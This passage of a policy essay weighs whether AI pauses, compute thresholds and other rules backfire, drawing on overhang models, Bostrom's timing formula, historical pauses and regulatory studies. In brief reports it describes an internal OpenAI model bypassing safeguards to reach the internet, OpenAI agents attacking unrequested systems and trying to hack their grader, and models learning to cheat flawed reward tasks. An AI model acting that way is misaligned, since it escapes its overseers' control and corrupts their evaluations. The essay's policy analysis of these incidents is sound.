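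Her factor of 16 requires a very long pause. The best-known proposal of 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked for a pause of at least six months. At her rate, chips would improve by only 15 percent in six months. Belrose also pointed out that cheaper chips make existing models stronger, because a model does better when it can try many answers and check them. Some of the improvement would therefore arrive gradually during the pause.

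### Catching up without getting ahead

A burst of progress after a pause doesn't necessarily make AI more capable than it would have been without one. Suppose capability rises by one unit a year, and AI becomes dangerous at 4 units. A complete pause begins now and lasts three years. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, from a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, distinguishes a full catch-up, a partial one and none at all. With invented numbers, they look like this:

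| Path | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Reaches 4 units | Time from 2 to 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Pause, full catch-up in a year | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Year 4 | 6 months |
| Pause, half the lost ground recovered in a year | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Midway through year 6 | 1.7 years |
| Pause, no catch-up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Year 7 | 2 years |

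The pause could bring dangerous AI forward only if it increased something that drives progress, for instance if companies that could not train larger models put far more effort into improving their algorithms. Otherwise, dangerous AI would arrive on the same date at worst. AI Impacts finds the exception implausible, since companies already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms.

The objection therefore depends on speed being dangerous in itself, and there is good reason to think it is. Researchers probably learn more from nearly dangerous models than from weak ones, and governments learn more about what to regulate. If progress fully catches up after the pause, the time spent between 2 and 4 units shrinks from two years to six months. The world gets 1.5 more years with weaker models and 1.5 fewer with stronger ones, so the pause is a bad trade if a year with the stronger models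 is worth more.

But that result depends on the catch-up being nearly complete. If developers recover only half the lost ground, the pause adds 1.8 years with weaker models and takes away about 0.3 years with stronger ones. The pause is then worthwhile if a year with the weaker models is worth more than a sixth of a year with the stronger ones. If it is worth half as much, the offset ratio, measured in useful research time, is 0.3 / 0.9, or about 0.33. With a full catch-up, the ratio is 1.5 / 0.75, or 2, and the pause backfires.

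A pause can also help simply by lasting longer than AI would have taken to become dangerous. If AI would have become dangerous in two years, a three-year pause delays the danger by at least one year, whatever happens afterwards. If dangerous AI is decades away, as some people think, a short pause now guarantees no such delay.

### How much would developers catch up?

Belrose's calculation assumes that chips would improve as quickly during a pause as without one. But AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and a long pause would cut their orders. Chipmakers would then have less money for research and less reason to build factories. Investors and students might also choose other fields and be slow to return. The strength of these effects depends on what the pause covers. If it stopped only the largest training runs, companies would still want chips to run their existing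 models.

Some opponents of a pause expect this effect to be overwhelming. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), wolajacy, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that progress depends on investment momentum that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter". This is a jeopardy objection about losing the benefits of AI, and it can't be combined with Belrose's, because there would be no burst of progress after a pause if investors didn't come back.

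Other technologies offer little evidence that a pause leads to a burst of progress. A 2023 search of several hundred graphs of technological progress found only one case resembling an overhang, the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, aircraft makers developed the jet engine. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to its old trend.

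Racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the pause in record-breaking did not slow engine development. AI and its chips are much more closely tied. The bandwidth of optical cables also stalled and then caught up, but it stalled because engineers had to solve three technical problems at once. After the United States ended Prohibition in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it. There was no sign of a sudden gain from better industrial methods, although good data on production costs are lacking.

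This search makes a burst seem less likely but doesn't rule it out. Governments rarely halt a technology completely and then lift all the restrictions, so an overhang could have appeared in only a few cases. AI developers can also rent a large amount of computing power at once, which is easier than rebuilding an industry.

Better methods now matter at least as much as better chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that improved algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities, though he thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu earlier estimated that, in computer vision, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. At that rate, three years of research would cut it by a factor of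 16, while chips would improve by a factor of 2.3 on Belrose's figures. A three-year pause that stopped large training runs but let research continue could therefore create an overhang of about 37, more than twice what she calculated for ten years of chip improvements alone. If the pause stopped research too, the overhang would be much smaller.

AI now does much of this research. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Scientific American. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During a pause researchers would have to keep using old models, so fewer discoveries would accumulate than if their AI assistants had kept improving.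 AI Impacts made this argument in general terms in 2023, adding that developers learn from each training run how to do the next one. Both effects make a full catch-up less likely. But AI-assisted research could move very fast once stronger models were available again, and the stage just before dangerous AI might be short with or without a pause.

### Ways to end a pause slowly

An overhang causes a burst only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. A restriction could end suddenly because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival country's success frightens the government into repealing it. AI Impacts therefore suggests a ceiling on training that rises gradually, or safety audits that continue after the pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a version of this. As Kaplan describes it, each company would cross each of a series of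 common limits only after reaching a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful phase-out, and thought that even a good one would leave developers with hardware improving faster than without the pause. The second point is true but matters less than it seems. In the example above, developers who recovered half the lost progress over three years instead of one would advance at 1.5 units a year, compared with the normal 1. They would take 16 months to go from 2 to 4 units, eight months less than without a pause, but would reach 4 units 20 months later than without one.

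Governments could also restrict chips. Belrose thought this was politically much harder than pausing software, because chips have many other uses. A limit on only the most advanced AI chips would spare most other users. Restricting chips would also do more to prevent an overhang than pausing software, because an industry that has delayed a large factory by five years can't catch up as quickly as a company can adopt a better algorithm.

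### Safety research with weaker models

Belrose also argued that a pause would hamper safety research while it lasted, whatever happened afterward. Safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on models, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. A pause would leave them with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. As a precedent, she cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people worried about AI did mostly theoretical work that she considered nearly useless and sometimes misleading.

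Those years are an imperfect precedent, because researchers then had nothing resembling a general AI system to study. During a pause, researchers could still study the strongest models built before it. Whether that is enough depends on how much they can learn from those models, and that has changed since 2023.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic agrees with Belrose about 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down made little sense then because models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says that learning about the dangers from those models would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI and how it goes wrong. If he is right, researchers would have plenty to do during a pause now. They would eventually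 need a stronger model to learn more, but a pause of a year or two might well end before then.

### Pauses that don't end

Matthew Barnett, another contributor to the 2023 debate, worried that a pause might last indefinitely. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Legislators might intend this from the start. Regulators might also make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban, or extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of its phase-out.

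Barnett thought a pause on AI would be especially hard to end if developers first had to prove that their models were safe, because nobody knew how to rule out that a model was hiding its intentions. A government that expected the overhang to cause a sudden jump in capability might also keep postponing the end of the pause. Over decades, cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more and more people train dangerous models. Barnett believed that stopping them all would probably require a worldwide police state, and he feared lasting damage to political culture even if the pause eventually ended.

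A pause can lead to a burst of catch-up progress only if it ends, since an overhang does no harm while nobody can use it. Barnett's reasoning also suggests that a pause is unlikely to last. He argues that any country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich, which is a strong reason to expect some country to break it. Bans on human cloning have lasted, but far less money was at stake. His argument is strongest against a permanent worldwide ban with close surveillance, and it gives little reason to oppose a six-month pause. But it gives supporters of a pause a reason to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to end it.

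### Bostrom's timing model

Even a perfectly managed pause delays the benefits of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long a delay is worthwhile. He uses "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI capable enough to transform medicine and most other fields. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and assumes a successful superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing.

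About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all those deaths, each year of delay leads to tens of millions of deaths that could have been avoided. These deaths are the same kind of harm that a pause is meant to prevent, so they count towards the pause's offset ratio.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If it is never launched, people have an average of 40 years left. People who survive the launch would permanently have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when 1,400 × (1 − *x*) is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold is this high because the model assumes such a large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence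 added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The choice becomes more realistic when waiting can make AI safer. Let the risk of catastrophe today be *p*, and let safety research reduce it at a continuous rate *s*. The annual death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. The wait that gives people the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

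unless the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, in which case it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent. If research cuts it by 1 percent of its remaining value each year, waiting isn't worth the deaths, and the formula recommends launching now. If research cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about eight months, and at 50 percent a year it is about two and a half years. At 90 percent a year it falls to 15 months, because the work is soon done. The starting risk matters a great deal. If it is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is more than nine years.

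This simple model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. The actual 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.75 percent of the world's population, because most people are decades from death. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for today's population getting older. Bostrom's more elaborate models are less sensitive to the death rate. In one of them, lowering the rate before launch to 1/1,400 lengthens the best pause, but not dramatically, partly because he also discounts future years by 3 percent annually.

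In those models, the pace of safety research changes over time. Before superintelligence is ready, researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once developers have built a system that they could launch, researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. Bostrom assumes that safety then improves very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and slowly after that. He sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause once the system is ready, for months or a few years. In some, it is even best to hurry until then, so that the productive period starts sooner.

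A late pause would also build up little overhang, because developers would already have built the system and would be holding back its use. But the burst of safety progress is an assumption, and without it there is no case for hurrying beforehand. Bostrom also models safety tests, which let a developer launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In his model, this does better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided that the people in charge act on the results.

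The larger limitation is that the analysis covers only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to make extinction less likely. Bostrom acknowledges this, and argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified from that point of view. Among people alive today, the old and seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the ideal delay.

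Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy on this basis, because real pauses can go wrong. An early pause that seems pointless may make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects with less oversight. He also lists the risks of overhang, secret programmes and a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban. He most favours a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, since that needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up, though the lead may be only a few months.

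### What happened after real pauses

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some recombinant DNA experiments, including those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work under strict precautions but to continue prohibiting the most dangerous experiments. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared outbreaks did not occur.

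Progress after Asilomar was fast, and by 1978 scientists had made bacteria produce human insulin. It isn't clear that this was catch-up progress, because the moratorium covered just part of the field for seven months, and researchers had first combined DNA in this way only in the early 1970s, so there was no established trend to return to. The episode is better evidence about how pauses end. Scientists replaced the moratorium with rules for each level of risk. Belrose doubted that politicians could manage this sort of gradual lifting, but in this case scientists designed it.

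A longer pause began in October 2014, when the United States government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily, and later exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017 with a new system for reviewing proposals. No rush of experiments followed. By early 2019 officials had approved only two influenza projects under the new system, even though the tools for reading and making genes had continued to improve.

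That is evidence against the claims that a pause must end in a burst of progress or that it will never end. But governments funded most of this research and could control how fast it resumed. AI companies have private money and strong commercial reasons to make up for lost time, so a burst is more likely in AI unless rules prevent it.

The halts in AI have been far shorter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal OpenAI model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its frontier training now runs without live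 internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. However the halts affect its later speed, OpenAI gained safeguards from them.

### Amodei's slowdown and the 14-day wait

Amodei's September essay asked for slower progress rather than a halt, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He also proposed that governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

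*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation, with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Under the suggested speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though a week later he said he would support a global, verifiable pause that included China.

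Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay had helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial".

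Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that delay will barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while research continues would delay these capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Developers would therefore make up about 94 percent of the lost time, which is close to the full catch-up that Belrose feared, though the amount of time involved is tiny.

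The 14-day wait does better in the same kind of model because it slows the research itself. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay builds up because the wait applies to each new AI model, but it remains short because researchers can continue with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of how AI would speed up research, so they do not independently confirm each other.

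None of them comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach critical capabilities once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 12 weeks. He compares this to driving towards a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

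Supporters of waiting periods have started designing them to avoid an overhang. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang, another LessWrong contributor, proposes that companies wait before using a new model internally but remain free to keep training. She decided against blocking training partly because better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90.

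The halts of 2026 can't show whether a long pause would lead to a burst of progress afterward. At Belrose's rate, chips improve by about 1 percent in two weeks and 3 percent in six. The nine-month estimate for algorithms implies gains of about 4 percent and 11 percent over the same periods. Gains that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. Research also continued during at least some of these halts, and competitors kept working. A useful test would require several leading companies to stop the same work for many months, and someone to measure how fast their models were improving before and after the pause.

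## How regulated companies adapt to rules

Companies can weaken a restriction without moving abroad or waiting for it to end. They can switch to something it doesn't cover, or rush to do what it forbids before it takes effect. A rule can also cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford it, which reduces their competition. Researchers have measured each of these effects in other fields, and each occurs only under certain conditions, which people can look for in AI.

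### Switching to something more dangerous

A rule can lead to substitution when the people it restricts can get something similar that it doesn't cover. As with displacement, if people replace a share S of the restricted activity with something k times as harmful, the offset ratio r is S × k. Refrigerator makers replaced CFCs almost completely, but the new chemicals did much less harm, so r stayed low. It was higher when opioid users switched to substitutes.

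OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases its opioid slowly. People who misused it crushed or dissolved the pills to get the whole dose at once. By 2010, overdose deaths from prescription opioids had nearly quadrupled since 1999. That August, the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. No law required the change, but it worked like a sudden restriction on supply.

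Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Every state got the new pills at the same time, but heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, starting immediately after the change. If heroin use had been spreading for an unrelated reason, there would be no obvious reason for it to spread fastest in those states. Alpert and colleagues attribute a substantial share of the later growth in American heroin deaths to the new pills. They found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in the most affected states, possibly because users also turned to other opioids, including fentanyl, which is more dangerous.

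In their summary for the Cato Institute, William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power report that opioid death rates levelled off after climbing rapidly, but heroin and opioid deaths combined did not fall. They call this one-for-one substitution, which means that r was about 1 and, by that measure, the new pill was futile rather than perverse.

Some evidence points the other way. In survey data, people who had misused OxyContin before the change misused painkillers less afterwards and were not relatively more likely to start using heroin. Deaths in the first few years also don't count the people who never became addicted because the pills were harder to abuse, so r may be lower over a longer period.

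A better pill would not have solved the problem, because people who already depended on opioids still wanted them. It might have helped to make methadone or buprenorphine treatment easy to get before the old pills disappeared, since some users would then have switched to something much safer than heroin.

### Limits on pretraining

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants the common limits he proposed for AI companies to depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it undergoes reinforcement learning.

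In December 2026 Kaplan of Anthropic replied that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own index of overall capability, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
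| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

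Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks. It has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A model that earns rewards for cheating in a badly designed task may learn to cheat elsewhere.

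The table is good evidence that a substitute exists, but it doesn't show how much extra reinforcement learning a limit on pretraining would cause. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincided with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Companies made that shift without a limit on pretraining. They would do a great deal of reinforcement learning anyway, so only the additional amount counts against the limit.

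Kaplan gives a reason to think that k is above 1 but doesn't estimate it. If companies regained half of the lost capability through reinforcement learning, and each unit regained were 1.5 times as dangerous as a unit lost, r would be 0.75 and the limit would still help. With half regained, the limit would backfire if k were above 2.

His remaining objection is that the limit would be futile. A company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. It would then comply with the limit on paper, and D would be close to zero.

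Pachocki had already said that the limits should use other measurements as well as loss. Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would remove most of the incentive to switch, because gains from reinforcement learning would count too. But companies can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, while they can test the model itself only once it exists and someone could steal it. Using both kinds of measure seems better than choosing one.

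### Compute thresholds and unreleased models

Whether an AI law applies to a model often depends on how much computation was used to train it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. Legislators like these thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts.

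California's threshold already misses some very capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). If his figures count everything the law counts, those models fall outside its definition.

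Computation is expensive, so Anthropic had a reason to economize even without the law. Any fixed threshold will gradually stop covering strong models as methods improve, even if nobody tries to avoid it. If the computation needed for a given model halves every nine months, as in the computer vision estimate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in two and a half years. The law's benefit shrinks over time, but this alone doesn't make AI more dangerous than it would have been without the law.

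Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that stronger AI would come from larger pretraining runs. He cited growing evidence that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. He was right about the laws, because long reasoning takes computation when someone uses the model, and a threshold on training computation doesn't count it. He also cited growing signs that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", but it has not, since the newest model in Anthropic's charts, from November 2026, has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

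Lowering the threshold would cover more strong models, but also more small developers. Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models, so that a large developer has the same duties for all its most capable models, however it trained them. That would fix the problem for Anthropic or OpenAI, but it wouldn't cover a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

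Rules that apply only when a company releases a model leave it free to keep the model for its own use. Anthropic's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released. 机器之心 points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. These examples show that keeping a model internal is a practical option, but they don't prove that regulation makes companies hold models back, because every model spends some time inside a company before release.

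A release rule may still do good, because criminals find it harder to misuse a model that is kept internal. But the model could escape its developer's control, thieves could copy it, and the company could use it to build stronger ones. Outside researchers would also have less chance to find its faults. The rule could add to these dangers, particularly if the company relied more on the model internally because it couldn't sell it.

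The solution is to apply safety duties when a company starts using a model internally. Amodei's proposed waiting period works this way, and SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such duties are harder to enforce than release rules because internal use, unlike a release, is visible only to people with access to the company.

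### Rushing to act before a rule applies

People have a reason to rush when they expect a restriction, can act before it applies, can keep what they gain, and expect to lose more by waiting than by acting early.

Lueck and Michael (2003) studied this among forest owners in North Carolina in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*. The Act prohibits killing an endangered species or damaging the habitat where it lives, but owners may cut down suitable forest before the species arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find a home. Under guidelines issued in 1985, an owner with a colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres. Estimates of the timber income lost to a single colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

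In Lueck and Michael's model, an owner does better by cutting early when

*p* × (*B* − *A*) > *C*

where *p* is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land and officials find them, *B* is the value of the timber, *A* is what the land could still earn under the restrictions, and *C* is the cost of cutting before the best time. Suppose the timber is worth $100,000, the restricted land could earn $20,000 from hunting and from selling pine needles as mulch, and cutting early costs $5,000. Cutting early then pays if the chance of restriction is above 6.25 percent.

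To test whether owners behaved this way, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots from 1984–85 and 1989–90. Owners harvested 385 of the plots between the surveys. Lueck and Michael measured the risk of restriction by the number of woodpecker colonies nearby, and controlled for differences in the trees, the land and the type of owner. A 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 percent chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171. The effect was not statistically significant for colonies within five miles, perhaps because some of those plots already had woodpeckers and their owners could not legally cut.

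In the Sandhills, the part of the state with the most woodpeckers, Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 4,125 and 13,318 acres to avoid the Act. Under ideal conditions, that forest could have supported 21 to 67 colonies. The Act protected about 84 colonies on private land there. If all 84 would have disappeared without it, r was between 0.25 and 0.8. If only half would have disappeared, r was between 0.5 and 1.6, and the Act may have backfired on private land. Lueck and Michael say they cannot determine the net effect from the data. Nobody knows how much of the protected forest owners would otherwise have cut, and the study didn't count owners who killed the birds or let their habitat deteriorate.

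Officials later reduced how much landowners lost financially by having woodpeckers on their land. In 1992 they drafted a manual that roughly halved the old pine forest an owner had to protect for each colony. From 1995 the Safe Harbor programme guaranteed owners no further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of pre-emptive cutting in the 1990s. This suggests that better design removed much of the problem, but it doesn't show which change was responsible.

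People can act much faster when they know a rule is about to change. In spring 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they usually did in a year.

In 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly ordered about $5 billion worth of AI chips from Nvidia because they feared tighter American export controls. The US government announced new controls that October with 30 days' notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main AI chips applied immediately. This blocked later deliveries, but chips that had already arrived stayed in China.

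The European Union also gave developers a reason to release models sooner. Its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but developers had until August 2027 to comply for any model already on the market. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Both releases came less than a week too late to qualify for the two extra years, so the extra time apparently mattered little to the companies. Both had already signed the EU's voluntary code of practice and would have had to do much of the work anyway. A stricter rule might have produced a different result.

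Rushing to train a larger model before a limit takes effect would be harder than rushing to cut trees before a logging limit. A landowner can cut trees in a few days, but an AI company that already uses all its chips can't quickly double the size of a training run. The company could more easily rush a release by cutting its safety tests short. Legislators can remove most of the incentive to rush by applying a rule to existing models as well as new ones. They can also enforce the rule soon after announcing it, though this gives companies less time to find cheap ways to comply.

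### When small companies can't afford to comply

Some compliance costs are about the same for every company. A $2 million audit would take 20 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year but only 0.02 percent for one that earns $10 billion. A rule can therefore help large companies if it also applies to their small competitors. Even without high fixed costs, it can help them if customers think a large supplier is legally safer.

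The best-studied example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organizations use personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg examined how the GDPR affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which suppliers each site used.

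A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. Market concentration rose by 17 percent on a standard index, from 146 to 171 on a scale that goes up to 10,000. In advertising, it rose by 25 percent. Websites that had used both Google's main advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook each lost some websites, but their competitors lost proportionally more. Concentration among the other suppliers fell.

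Concentration rose about as much on websites that had installed tools to request users' consent as on those that hadn't. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites' choices caused the increase, rather than users' willingness to trust familiar names.

By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. It's unclear whether the effect faded. The number of suppliers per website had been growing for years, which could hide a lasting loss, and regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The study didn't measure prices, so it can't show whether the large suppliers took advantage of their position. It also didn't estimate the value of the privacy people gained when websites shared their data with fewer companies.

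Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, which tracked 4.1 million mobile apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. The losses included apps that would have become popular. They estimated from a model of the market that consumers would eventually lose about 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one that was ready.

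GDPR applies to any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so it was hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also removing old and low-quality apps from its store around the same time. On 29 March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, more than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the timing of Google's policy changes did not fit, but their estimate that GDPR drove out a third of apps is probably too high. The survey is better evidence that GDPR drove out some apps, though it covered only developers who had stayed in business. Janßen and colleagues also left out the value of the additional privacy, so their study can't show whether the law did more good than harm.

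These studies support a jeopardy objection, that protecting privacy harmed competition and innovation, but they don't show that GDPR made privacy worse. Johnson and colleagues did find that the largest suppliers' share grew more in services likely to use personal data than in others. That could be a privacy problem if people worry more about one company knowing everything than about many companies each knowing a little.

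Exempting small app developers from the most expensive duties would probably have saved some of their apps but left users with somewhat less privacy. An exemption might have helped small advertising companies less, because website owners would still have worried about being liable for sharing data with them. An inexpensive official certificate showing that a supplier complied with the law would address that worry more directly.

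### Do leading AI companies want rules that protect them?

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture fear a similar result but think the companies intend it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals for slowing AI all benefit Anthropic, which in his view is winning the race. He believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its competitors would have more to change. He also doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies would stay independent. If they earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company.

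Karpf's answer is tougher government enforcement. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them, but concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to the courts and existing law. He argues, plausibly, that a few large companies gain enough from a skewed rule to lobby for it, while the harm to everyone else is spread too thinly for them to organize against it. But he applies this argument to technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT, and in that general form it is a stock objection that can't show which AI rules are skewed.

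Size thresholds are a strong answer to complaints about fixed costs. The California and New York laws reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the cost of an audit can't drive a start-up out of business. The answer is weaker if business customers come to prefer models from companies that the law covers, as websites preferred Google. A company with revenue just below the threshold would also have a reason not to grow.

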